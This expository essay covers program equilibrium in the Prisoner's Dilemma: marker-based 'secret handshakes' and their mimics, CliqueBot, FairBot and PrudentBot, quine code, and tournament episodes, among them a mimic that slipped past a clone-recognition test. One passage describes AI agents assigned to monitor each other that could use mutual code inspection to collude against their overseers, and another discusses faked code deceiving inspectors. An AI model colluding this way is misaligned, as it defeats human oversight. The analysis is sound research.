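# Conditioning cooperation on a counterpart's whole policy rather than on a surface marker

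## The dilemma and why defectors can copy a marker

In game theory, a conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates only with counterparts that pass its test. Without a test, defectors would benefit from its cooperation and give nothing in return. Some tests check for a badge, which is anything the counterpart can show, such as a colour, a password or a gesture. Others examine the counterpart's entire decision procedure, which is hard to do with a person but much easier with a computer program, whose code another program can read. A well-known weakness of badges is that defectors can copy them. A test of the whole procedure seems to avoid this weakness, because anything that passes must cooperate. How far this holds is an open question in the theory of games between programs, and it matters for software agents, including AI systems, that may be able to inspect one another before they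 interact.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Both kinds of test usually use the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice and with no way to bind themselves beforehand. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that the mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the story about prisoners. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

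The table gives one player's payoffs. The counterpart's are the mirror image.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the counterpart cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the counterpart defects. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

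Any payoffs ranked in the same order make a Prisoner's Dilemma. These numbers are convenient because cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the counterpart's by 3, whatever the counterpart does.

In this one-shot game, the players meet only once, so neither can answer a defection in a later round. Strategies such as tit-for-tat (start by cooperating, then copy the counterpart's last move) rely on such answers to keep cooperation going in repeated play. The dominance argument depends on holding the counterpart's move fixed while comparing a player's two moves. This premise can fail if the counterpart reacts to something about the player, and every form of conditional cooperation in a one-shot game relies on such a reaction.

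### The secret handshake

The simplest thing an agent can react to is a marker, an observable feature such as a signal, label or string that a counterpart can display whatever it does next. A policy is the complete rule that determines what an agent does in every situation, including against each possible counterpart. Even a long sequence of moves can be a marker. One entry in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated game, published in 1980, tried to recognise its own twin from the twin's first 56 moves. A rival that reproduced those moves could have passed for the twin and then played any strategy.

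In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, the economist Arthur Robson (1990) used evolutionary game theory to work out what a marker can achieve. In this kind of game theory, individuals play inherited strategies rather than reasoning about the game, and strategies that earn more leave more offspring. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone plays it, any small group of invaders playing another strategy earns less and dies out. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection is evolutionarily stable.

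Robson took a population where everyone defects and earns 0, and added a mutant that sends a costless signal and cooperates only with opponents that send it too. When the mutant meets a native, it sees no signal and defects, so it also earns 0. When two mutants meet, each sees the other's signal, both cooperate, and each earns 2. The mutants do as well as the natives against natives and better against each other, so they spread. The device is called the "secret handshake" because the mutants recognise one another by a signal that the natives neither send nor notice.

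Then a second mutant appears that sends the signal but defects against everyone. It is a mimic, an agent that passes another agent's test for cooperators and then defects against that agent.

Suppose the population is large and pairs form at random. Let *h* be the share of handshakers and *m* the share of mimics, and let the rest be plain defectors who send no signal. A handshaker earns 2 from each handshaker it meets, −1 from each mimic and 0 from each plain defector:

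handshaker's average payoff = 2*h* − *m*

A mimic earns 3 from each handshaker, because the handshaker cooperates and the mimic does not, and 0 from everyone else:

mimic's average payoff = 3*h*

The mimic's payoff exceeds the handshaker's by *h* + *m* in every possible mix of the population. A handshaker loses 1 by cooperating each time it meets a signaller, and signallers make up a share *h* + *m* of those it meets. A mimic receives the same cooperation from handshakers but loses nothing, because it never cooperates. Plain defectors earn 0 in every mix.

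| Moment | *h* | *m* | Handshaker | Mimic | Plain defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakers are spreading, no mimics yet | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 (the first to arrive) | 0 |
| Handshakers are nearly everywhere | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.79 | 2.70 | 0 |
| Mimics have caught up | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Mimics dominate | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.60 | 0 |

Handshakers do better than plain defectors as long as *m* is less than 2*h*, but they never do better than mimics. In the standard model of selection, where a type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average, the logarithm of the ratio *m*/*h* rises at the rate *h* + *m*. This rise can slow when signallers are scarce, but it cannot reverse. In the last row of the table, handshakers already do worse than agents that never signalled.

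A signal that lowers every sender's payoff by the same amount, *k*, does not remove the mimic's advantage. The handshaker earns 2*h* − *m* − *k* and the mimic earns 3*h* − *k*, so the gap is still *h* + *m*. To close it, the signal would have to lower the mimic's payoff by at least *h* + *m* more than the handshaker's. Since the two shares cannot add up to more than 1, an extra reduction of 1 for mimics alone, equal to what a defector saves by not cooperating, would always be enough. But a feature that lowers payoffs more for agents who intend to defect is no longer quite a marker, because its effect depends on what the agent goes on to do.

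A shared cost does change how signallers fare against plain defectors. The first handshakers now spread only if 2*h* exceeds *k*, so a handful of them in a big population may die out before they find one another. Once mimics have driven out the handshakers, they still bear the cost *k* of a signal that no longer brings cooperation, so plain defectors displace them. If the signal is free, nothing removes the mimics, and the old handshake still can't identify cooperators.

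Robson concluded that a population playing the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently. His main result concerned games with several stable strategies that have different payoffs, where the handshake can move a population to the better outcome permanently. In a coordination game, where both players want to match and one way of matching is better than the other, an agent that sends the signal and then fails to play the better action only hurts itself. The handshake fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent gains by sending the signal and then defecting.

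### How often cooperation survives the imitators

A population of mimics behaves like a population of defectors, so a new handshake can invade it just as the old one invaded the original defectors. Agents with the new signal cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, including bearers of the old signal. They spread until a defector copies the new signal.

Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya modeled this sequence formally in a 1999 working paper, *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, mutants can send a possibly costly signal before each round, and a second wave of mutants imitates the signal and defects. Play then cycles between cooperation and defection. As mutations become rarer, the share of time the population spends cooperating approaches one half. When mutations are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time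 waiting for the next mutant, so the share would be one half if a new handshake and an imitator took equally long to appear on average.

The figure of one half needs some care, because the abstract of Wiseman and Yilankaya's 2001 journal version says only that cooperation occurs "a positive fraction of the time" as mutation probabilities approach zero, which could mean a half or much less. Both versions include simulations with mutation rates above zero. In the working paper's runs, cooperation could last for long periods, and it did best when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and the extra gain from defecting alone was small. Both versions also report the odd finding that in some cases a larger reward for unilateral defection raised the level of cooperation.

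A population that keeps inventing new markers can cooperate for a good part of its history. But no single marker stays reliable, and an agent that trusts one cannot tell from the marker alone whether defectors have started copying it.

Biologists call the same structure the green-beard effect, Richard Dawkins's name for an idea of W. D. Hamilton's: a gene that gives its carriers a visible trait, the ability to recognise it in others and a tendency to help whoever has it. The obvious way to cheat is to grow the beard and skip the altruism, as Sigmund (2009), *Sympathy and similarity*, puts it, and in models where the link between beard and behaviour is neither too tight nor too loose, cooperators survive by moving to a new colour whenever defectors have faked the old one. Sigmund also describes real green beards in social amoebae and yeast that are hard to fake because the trait is a surface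 protein that sticks to copies of itself, so displaying it and acting on it are nearly the same thing. A well-known simulation of arbitrary tags, in Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, produced frequent donations but is no evidence that a marker can withstand mimics, because its model excludes agents that copy a tag exactly and give nothing to its other bearers. Each agent has a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance, and it donates to another agent when their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. Agents donated in 73.6% of encounters, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations. Mutants with a tag close to everyone else's and a very low tolerance do free-ride, and they repeatedly bring the donation rate down. But tolerance cannot fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always donate to each other.

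### Reading the counterpart's program

A handshaker and a mimic send the same signal, and both defect against anyone who does not send it. They differ only in how they treat other signallers. A test for the marker cannot detect this difference because it lies in the policy, so the natural remedy is to test the policy itself.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote that the green beard is vulnerable to mutants that bear the label without the altruism, while his own model was the extreme case in which the label is the gene itself. He came to the subject through a philosophical puzzle. Anatol Rapoport had argued in 1966 that a rational player can expect an equally rational counterpart in the same position to reach the same decision. Both would then cooperate or both would defect, so cooperation would be the sensible choice. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument",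 and it leads quickly into questions about free will and about causes that work backwards. To avoid these questions, he replaced the players with computer programs and dropped any assumption that they are rational.

In Howard's imaginary tournament, programs cannot recognise opponents they have met before. Each program receives the text of its opponent's program as data before it moves, and it must produce an answer within a set time. Howard credited the idea to K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a whole program as a single integer, so this visible marker would specify everything the player would do.

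The modern term for this arrangement is a program game: a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses the move. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a compact definition for two players. Let the players submit programs *p*₁ and *p*₂. Program *p*₁ takes the text of *p*₂ as its input and returns a move, *p*₁(*p*₂), and *p*₂ does the same with the text of *p*₁. Player 1 then receives

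*u*₁( *p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁) )

where *u*₁ is the ordinary payoff from the Prisoner's Dilemma table. Programs may randomise. Every program has to end in a move, so the definition either admits only programs that are sure to stop or assigns a default, such as defection, to those that run for ever. The players themselves choose their programs without seeing each other's choice. Only the programs do the reading.

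A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different program. It is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves.

That substitution removes the dominance argument's premise that the counterpart's move is fixed. Defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating against any fixed move, but the counterpart's program now reads the player's program and may respond to a change in it. If both programs cooperate and one player switches to a program that defects, the counterpart's program may defect on reading it. The player then gains 1 by not cooperating but loses the 3 it received from the counterpart's cooperation, so its payoff falls from 2 to 0.

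Several people found this independently. R. Preston McAfee had the result in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", which Howard discovered only as his own article was about to go to print. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the idea in his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998). *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" and its general definition. All four got cooperation with essentially the same program, which cooperates if the counterpart's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

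Tennenholtz had software agents on the internet in mind. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, and each would like to keep their own space closed while the other shares. He traced the construction to John von Neumann's early account of the computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) lists more recent candidates for the same analysis: the people who design AI agents, the agents themselves, smart contracts, and language models whose "programs" are human-written prompts.

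Tennenholtz also proved that program reading can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. His theorem covers any game with finitely many players and moves. The payoffs that some program equilibrium achieves are exactly those that the players can reach by choosing their moves, at random if they like, and that give each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, that minimum is 0, because a player gets at best 0 against a counterpart that always defects. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, meets this condition. Mutual defection, which gives each player 0, also meets it, and a pair of programs that always defect is a program equilibrium because neither player could change the other's move by submitting a different program. The payoffs can also be unequal. If one player always cooperates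 and the other cooperates half the time, the first averages 0.5 and the second 2.5, and some pair of programs achieves these payoffs in equilibrium.

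## The argument that copying a whole policy means cooperating

A defector can copy a signal and still defect, because sending the signal doesn't determine its next move. A complete program includes the rule for choosing that move, so a defector copying the program would have to copy the rule too. The case for testing whole programs is a short deductive argument based on this difference.

Let A be the program that does the inspecting and B the counterpart's program. The argument has five premises.

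1. A cooperates only if the program it reads passes its test.
2. The program A reads is the one that makes the counterpart's move.
3. A reads everything the move depends on, including memory, tools and any other inputs.
4. The program stays the same between the inspection and the move.
5. The test is sound, meaning that only programs that cooperate with A pass it.

Therefore, A never cooperates with a counterpart that defects against it.

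If A cooperates, then the program it read has passed the test. Because the test is sound, that program cooperates with A. The other premises ensure that this program alone produces the counterpart's move, so the counterpart cooperates too.

No program can therefore be accepted by A and still defect against A. If someone writing a mimic keeps the instruction to defect, the program fails the test and earns 0. If they remove it, the program passes and earns 2. Neither version earns the 3 that a mimic gets from a handshaker. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a program with this protection unexploitable, meaning that no counterpart defects against it while it cooperates.

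### The exact-copy rule

Howard, Tennenholtz and others independently found the program with the simplest test that is sound. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. In the version in *Math for AI safety* (2026), the two source codes must match byte for byte.

CliqueBot needs its own text to make the comparison. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. In Tennenholtz's version, the computer that runs both programs also holds both texts as files and can compare them. A program can also rebuild its own text by quining, which means storing a template of itself with a gap and filling the gap with the template.

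Only one text passes CliqueBot's test, so only one program needs to be checked for soundness. CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself because the two texts match, which it can establish without predicting or analyzing what the other program does.

| Counterpart's program | CliqueBot's move | Counterpart's move | CliqueBot's payoff | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
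| CliqueBot with "cooperate" changed to "defect" | Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3 | −1 |

The second row is the attempted mimic. Its author has changed a single word, so the texts differ and CliqueBot defects. The last row shows that a sound test can reject a program that would have cooperated, because soundness only rules out accepting a program that would defect.

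### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

Being unexploitable is not enough to make a program worth submitting, since a program that always defects is unexploitable too. CliqueBot has the further advantage that when two players both submit it, neither has a reason to switch to another program.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If only one player switches to another program, the texts no longer match, so CliqueBot defects. The new program then earns 0 if it defects, −1 if it cooperates and something in between if it randomises, so the player who switched gets at most 0 instead of 2. The game is symmetric, so neither player gains by switching alone, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

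Tennenholtz proved this for every Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who deviates gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is by definition lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The proof uses only the fact that the new program's text differs from CliqueBot's, so even a far more sophisticated program would earn no more than 0. Even a harmless rewording of CliqueBot lowers the player's payoff by 2.

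Tennenholtz's theorem that program equilibria can sustain many other outcomes also relies on comparing texts. Economists call such a result a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. In the proof, all players submit the same program text. It lists each player's agreed move and, for each player who might deviate, the moves the others would use to push that player's payoff as low as they can. The program checks which player it is acting for and compares the other texts with its own. It plays its agreed move if they all match, but if one player's text differs, it plays the move listed for punishing that player.

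This makes even the unequal split of 0.5 and 2.5 stable. The player who gets 0.5 can't do better by submitting a different text, because the other player's program would then defect and leave them with at most 0. In a repeated game, the punishment would come in later rounds, but here the program can punish within the game's single round because it reacts to the other player's text and doesn't have to wait for a bad move.

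### What a mimic could do if a premise failed

In Tennenholtz's model, the players give their programs to a shared computer that both compares and runs them, so the program shown is certain to be the one that runs. Without such an arrangement, a mimic could send CliqueBot's text and run a different program that defects. The text would then be only a surface marker, and the mimic would earn 3.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply the theory to human institutions as well as software, and assume that each party can see the other's "true operating procedures". That is a substantial assumption even for a company that publishes its bylaws, because its staff may follow other rules in practice. In their sketch of how two institutions could cooperate on this basis, representatives inspect each other's culture and personnel as well as the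 written policies. An inspector of a learned AI system would have to know that the weights it examined (the numbers that training produced) are the ones in use.

Even when the text is genuine, two programs with identical text can make different moves if they receive different inputs. Tennenholtz's folk theorem relies on this, since the same text plays one part for player 1 and another for player 2. Telling the program which player it is does no harm, because the text specifies what it does in each role. But suppose both players submit a text that ends by following whatever instruction is in a private memory file. A mimic's owner can write "defect" in the file, and the mimic will defect even though the texts match. The inspector must either see the file or establish that the program cooperates whatever the file contains.

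The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* receive random numbers as well as the counterpart's code. Neither player chooses these numbers, so neither can hide a decision in them. The paper also mentions prompts for language models as possible programs. But two models may respond differently to the same prompt, so an agent that reads only the prompt has not read the whole policy.

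The argument also requires that B stay the same after A inspects it. Once A has inspected B and settled on cooperating, A's move is fixed, and the dominance argument applies again. If B's owner can then replace B with a program that defects, the owner gets 3 instead of 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for people whose intentions are visible to others, a condition the philosopher David Gauthier called transparency. It is unclear why such a person would carry out an intention when ignoring it gives a higher payoff. The entry describes conditional strategies as more convincing when they are fixed algorithms that define a kind of player, a view it associates with Peter Danielson and Howard. The designer then makes only one choice, before the inspection.

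This answer works only if something stops the designer from making a second choice, because the designer would still gain by switching late. Tennenholtz's shared computer prevents this by running the same files it has compared. It is harder to test an agent that learns or reconsiders its plans, since its behaviour can change without anyone editing it. The way it changes is then part of its policy, and a sound test would have to cover every change that could happen before the move. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that program equilibrium requires the designers to be rational but avoids the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason.

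Finally, a mimic could attack the test itself. If CliqueBot compared only the first thousand characters, a mimic could copy those and put the instruction to defect after them. A test can also fail by accepting every program that it can't prove will defect. CupodBot, one of the programs that Critch and colleagues study, cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its counterpart will defect. Against a program that always defects, CupodBot can't find a proof with a limit of ten characters, so it cooperates and gets −1. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds one and defects.

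FairBot, by contrast, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its counterpart cooperates with it, so a failed search leads to defection. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot cannot be exploited provided that Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic, proves only true statements. If the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove every statement, and FairBot would cooperate with everyone, including defectors. Mathematicians generally trust the axioms, so a mimic is more likely to succeed by exploiting a bug in the software that checks the proofs.

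### Is complete transparency even possible?

The argument assumes that two programs can have full access to each other. According to *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection*, complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, one player's strategy is to make the same move as the other, and the other's is to make the opposite move, so no pair of moves satisfies both.

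Program games avoid the contradiction because each program reads its counterpart's text, which exists whether or not anyone can work out what the program will do. If two programs each ran the other to find out its move, neither would ever finish, but the rules of program games provide for this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) allows only programs that always stop when they run on one another. Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops, so every program stops. CliqueBot doesn't predict its counterpart's move, so the problem doesn't arise for it.

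The example does show that no sound test can accept every program that cooperates with the inspector. Suppose the inspector, A, always reaches a decision, and a counterpart runs A and then does the opposite of what A decides. If A accepted the counterpart, the counterpart would defect. A sound test must therefore reject it, even though it then cooperates.

### The objection that source code can be faked

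A common objection to results about program games is that perfect mutual knowledge is very hard to achieve in any real situation. One side may have more computing power, better access to the other's code or some chance of passing off false code as its own. Even genuine code can mislead, because a bug may make a program do something other than what it appears to do, and an attacker can use a small bug to cause a large change in behaviour.

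Each of these points is an objection to a premise. Faked code means A has not read the program that makes the move, limited access means A has not read everything, and a hidden bug can make the test unsound. None of them is a case in which all five premises hold and A still cooperates with a defector, which is what it would take to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

But the argument, though valid, applies only to agents whose situation meets its premises. *Math for AI safety* claims that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot, but it makes this claim for "the source-code model", which assumes full access from the start. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. They write that in practice an agent may be able to send questions to another AI model without seeing its weights, or may know only that both models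 come from the same company.

Cooperation could survive some successful fakery. Suppose that a faked copy of CliqueBot's text deceives the other player's CliqueBot with probability *e*, and that CliqueBot defects whenever it detects the fake. The mimic's average payoff is 3*e*, while a real copy gets 2, so faking is better only if *e* is greater than two thirds. At *e* = 0.5, the mimic averages 1.5 and its victim averages −0.5. The victim is no longer safe from exploitation, but a player who wants the highest payoff still does better by submitting the real CliqueBot. If fakes always succeed, the mimic gets 3, and two CliqueBots are no longer in equilibrium.

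A is protected against mimics if it reads B correctly, whether or not B can read A. But for the incentives to cooperate to hold, each program must be able to read the other. If B cooperated without being able to read A, A's owner could replace A with a program that always defects and get a payoff of 3.

### What passing the test does not guarantee

If all the premises hold, an accepted program cooperates with the program that inspected it, but the argument doesn't show how it treats other programs. CliqueBot passes its own test but defects against a program that always cooperates. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, is a stricter version of FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove both that its counterpart cooperates with it and that its counterpart would defect against a program that always defects. The table gives each row program's move against each column program, with C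 for cooperate and D for defect.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot | D | C | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot | D | C | C | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |

Whenever CliqueBot, FairBot or PrudentBot cooperates, its counterpart cooperates too, so all three are unexploitable. But they differ in which programs they cooperate with. FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, even though PrudentBot would defect against a program that always cooperates, gaining 3 and leaving it with −1. CliqueBot and FairBot each cooperate with their own copies but defect against each other. Oesterheld notes that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is incompatible in the same way with each of the more flexible programs he examines. Whether a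 program is a "cooperator" therefore depends on its counterpart, and a program that passes one counterpart's test may fail another's.

Cooperation may also harm people outside the game. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents assigned to check one another. If each agent is tempted to report the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against their overseers. Reliable inspection would help these agents trust each other, which is the opposite of what the overseers want.

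Acceptance reveals little about motives either. The equilibrium proof assumes only that each player wants a higher payoff for itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds. Each would most like to spend its money cleaning its own town's streets, but both would rather that they both gave to fighting global warming than that they both cleaned streets. If AI systems with readable code manage the funds, each fund can commit to giving if the other does, without caring about the other's town. A selfish designer and a generous one may submit exactly the same text, and CliqueBot would treat them alike. Their difference in motive matters if a premise fails, because a selfish designer who finds a way to switch programs after the inspection has a reason to use it.

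Finally, the argument doesn't show that players will submit programs that test each other. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any game, every Nash equilibrium in fixed moves does too. A player who expects the other to submit a program that always defects loses nothing by submitting CliqueBot, since either choice earns 0. But CliqueBot earns 2 only if the other player submits exactly the same text, and the argument includes no way for two players who have never communicated to settle on the same text.

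## Why exact-copy rules fail on harmless rewriting

Two players who both submit CliqueBot are in equilibrium, but only if their texts match exactly. People who write the program separately will almost certainly produce different texts, so their programs will defect against each other even though both authors wanted to cooperate.

### How a program compares its own text

CliqueBot can rebuild its own text by filling a placeholder in a stored template with the template itself. The technique takes its name from quines, programs that, as *Quine Programs* explains, print their own source code without reading the file that contains it. CliqueBot compares the result with the counterpart's text instead of printing it. In Python, the whole program takes three lines:

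```python
def move(other):
    t = 'def move(other):\n    t = %r\n    return "C" if other == t %% t else "D"'
    return "C" if other == t % t else "D"
```

Here `other` is the counterpart's text and `t` is the stored template. Inside the template, `%r` is the placeholder, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The expression `t % t` inserts the template, with its quotation marks, into its own placeholder, which produces the full text of the three-line program.

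Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program in any general-purpose programming language can use its own source code. Barasz and colleagues use the corresponding result for logical formulas, the diagonal lemma, to define a CliqueBot as a formula of arithmetic.

The three-line program is easy to break by accident. Many text editors add a line break at the end of a file when they save it. The template doesn't include that line break, so the text the program rebuilds is one character shorter than the file. If both players submit the saved file, their programs are identical but still defect, because each compares the other's file with the rebuilt text, which lacks the line break.

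### What a small change costs

Caspar Oesterheld gave two more examples in *49*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety research (Filan, 2026). One author might type an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Either difference makes both programs defect.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy also makes the two programs defect against each other, although a computer ignores comments when it runs a program. Renaming a variable has the same effect. Versions in C++ and Python defect against each other too, and matching the spacing could not make their texts identical. In each case, each player's payoff falls from 2 to 0.

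Suppose that *k* wordings of CliqueBot are equally common in a large population and that programs meet at random. A program meets its own wording with probability 1/*k* and earns 2. Otherwise both programs defect and it earns 0. Its average payoff is

(1/*k*) × 2 + (1 − 1/*k*) × 0 = 2/*k*

With ten wordings, the average is 0.2 instead of 2. Ten is a low number. An author who makes ten harmless yes-or-no choices, such as which branch to put first or whether to add a comment, can arrive at any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 texts. If authors make these choices at random, the average payoff is about 0.002. CliqueBot still does no worse than a program that always defects, which would earn 0 here, but it has lost nearly all its advantage.

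A wording with share *p* of the population earns 2*p*, so wordings with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 earn 1.4 and 0.6. An author therefore does best to use the most common wording, but has to find out which one that is before submitting.

### Agreeing on one text

In 2013, Alex Mennen organised a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the internet forum LessWrong, where entrants faced this problem. Each person submitted one function, written in the programming language Scheme, that played every other entry once. The function received the other entry's source code and had ten seconds to return a move.

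Entrants discussed strategy in public before the deadline. One suggested that everyone begin their program with the same code, which would cooperate if the first 117 characters of the two programs matched and otherwise run whatever strategy came next. Another posted a template as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. The template's first version was full of bugs, and the forum's software garbled the indentation.

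The corrected template recorded when the program started. A third entrant noticed that the matching didn't need this and proposed a shorter version. The template's author tested the timing, found that it made no significant difference, and kept it anyway because the code was already public. The third entrant later remarked that nobody could tell how many people would copy the template exactly and how many would drop the unnecessary part. The version that more people used would gain more from mutual cooperation, even if it wasn't the better program.

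Mennen then ruled that copying someone else's code broke the limit of one entry per person. Entrants could still describe their programs' behaviour to one another, but this didn't help an exact-copy rule, because many programs with different code fit the same description.

Oesterheld told Filan that the problem can be easy to solve when people talk beforehand, because one can show the other a program and ask them to submit it too. It is much harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, or when the programs do more than play a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

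### A CliqueBot inside a wrapper

Some entrants thought the quine was an unnecessary complication and asked Mennen to give each program its own text as a second input. One of them then showed how to get around such an input with a wrapper, a short program that contains CliqueBot. The wrapper ignores the text it receives as its own and gives CliqueBot the original, unwrapped text instead, so CliqueBot runs exactly as it would alone.

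The table shows each row program's move against each column program.

| | Original CliqueBot | Wrapped CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|
| Original CliqueBot | C | D |
| Wrapped CliqueBot | C | D |

The two rows are the same because both programs cooperate with the original text and defect against everything else, including the wrapped version. When the two meet, the wrapped CliqueBot earns −1 and the original earns 3. Two wrapped copies earn 0 each. The file with the extra line break is a wrapped CliqueBot that its author made by mistake, because it rebuilds the text without the line break and would cooperate with that text.

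The entrant who proposed the wrapper noticed that the original and wrapped programs still differ when each is given a false version of its own text, because only the original responds to it. This can't happen in the game, where every program receives its true text. If the programs use quines, they don't take their own text as input, so the wrapped version behaves exactly like the original.

### Extensional and intensional rules

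*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) defines two terms that describe this failure. In the game, strategies are written documents, and a language model determines whether each one would share money with the other's author or keep it all. The definitions also apply to programs.

Let *d*(*s*, *r*) be the move that program *s* makes against program *r*. Programs *r* and *r*′ are behaviourally equivalent if, for every program *x* in the pool,

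*d*(*r*, *x*) = *d*(*r*′, *x*) and *d*(*x*, *r*) = *d*(*x*, *r*′)

Two programs *r* and *r*′ are behaviourally equivalent if they act alike and other programs treat them alike. A rule *s* is extensional if *d*(*s*, *r*) = *d*(*s*, *r*′) whenever *r* and *r*′ are behaviourally equivalent. Any other rule is intensional, meaning that it reacts to features that have no behavioural consequence. Glass's examples of such features are self-labels, style and keyword handshakes.

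Read literally, the definition makes every rule in the pool extensional. "Every program *x*" includes *s* itself, so if *s* treats *r* and *r*′ differently, they are not equivalent and the difference doesn't make *s* intensional. The definition works as intended if the comparison leaves out how the rule under test, in any wording, treats the two programs. Suppose every program in the pool except the CliqueBots judges only by moves. The original and wrapped CliqueBots are then equivalent, since they make the same moves and the other programs treat them alike. CliqueBot accepts one and rejects the other, so it is intensional.

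Two CliqueBots that each rebuild their own wording are harder to classify. As Filan observed, they behave differently, because each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. Comparing them only by how they treat impartial programs, which don't favour any particular text, would make CliqueBot equivalent to a program that always defects, because it defects against all impartial programs. The *k* wordings in the earlier calculation are equivalent only in the looser sense that each applies the same rule to its own text.

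Unlike the secret handshake, CliqueBot never cooperates with a mimic. But it still rejects willing cooperators, as the handshake does, over differences that don't affect their next move, such as a stray space. *Math for AI safety* calls it "a poor citizen" for this reason, and Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

Rejecting all unfamiliar code is sensible caution only if that code is unlikely to cooperate. With these payoffs, rejecting a program that would have cooperated forgoes 2, while accepting a defector loses only 1. Let *q* be the chance that an unfamiliar program will cooperate if accepted, and suppose that it otherwise defects. Accepting it earns 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 on average, which is better than the 0 from rejecting it if *q* is above one third. But *q* falls once a program accepts unfamiliar code,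 because people then have a reason to write mimics. A useful repair therefore has to accept harmless rewordings while still rejecting mimics.

### Repairs to the comparison

The obvious first fix is to ignore spaces and comments. This prevents some accidental mismatches, but spaces can change what a program does. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a branch. Unindenting the line that chooses "defect" can move it out of its branch, turning a program that defects only against strangers into one that defects against everyone. A test that ignores spaces would treat the two programs as identical.

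A mimic exploited a similar gap in *The Darwin Game* (2020), a later LessWrong tournament in which players repeatedly chose whole numbers from 0 to 5. The rules encouraged coordination, and several players agreed to submit "CloneBots" that recognised one another from their code. The recognition test split each program into lines with a standard Python function, which treats a rare control character as a line break, though Python doesn't when it runs a program. One member of the group put this character inside a comment, so the test split the comment into separate lines while Python skipped all of it. The program passed as a CloneBot and then defected from the group.

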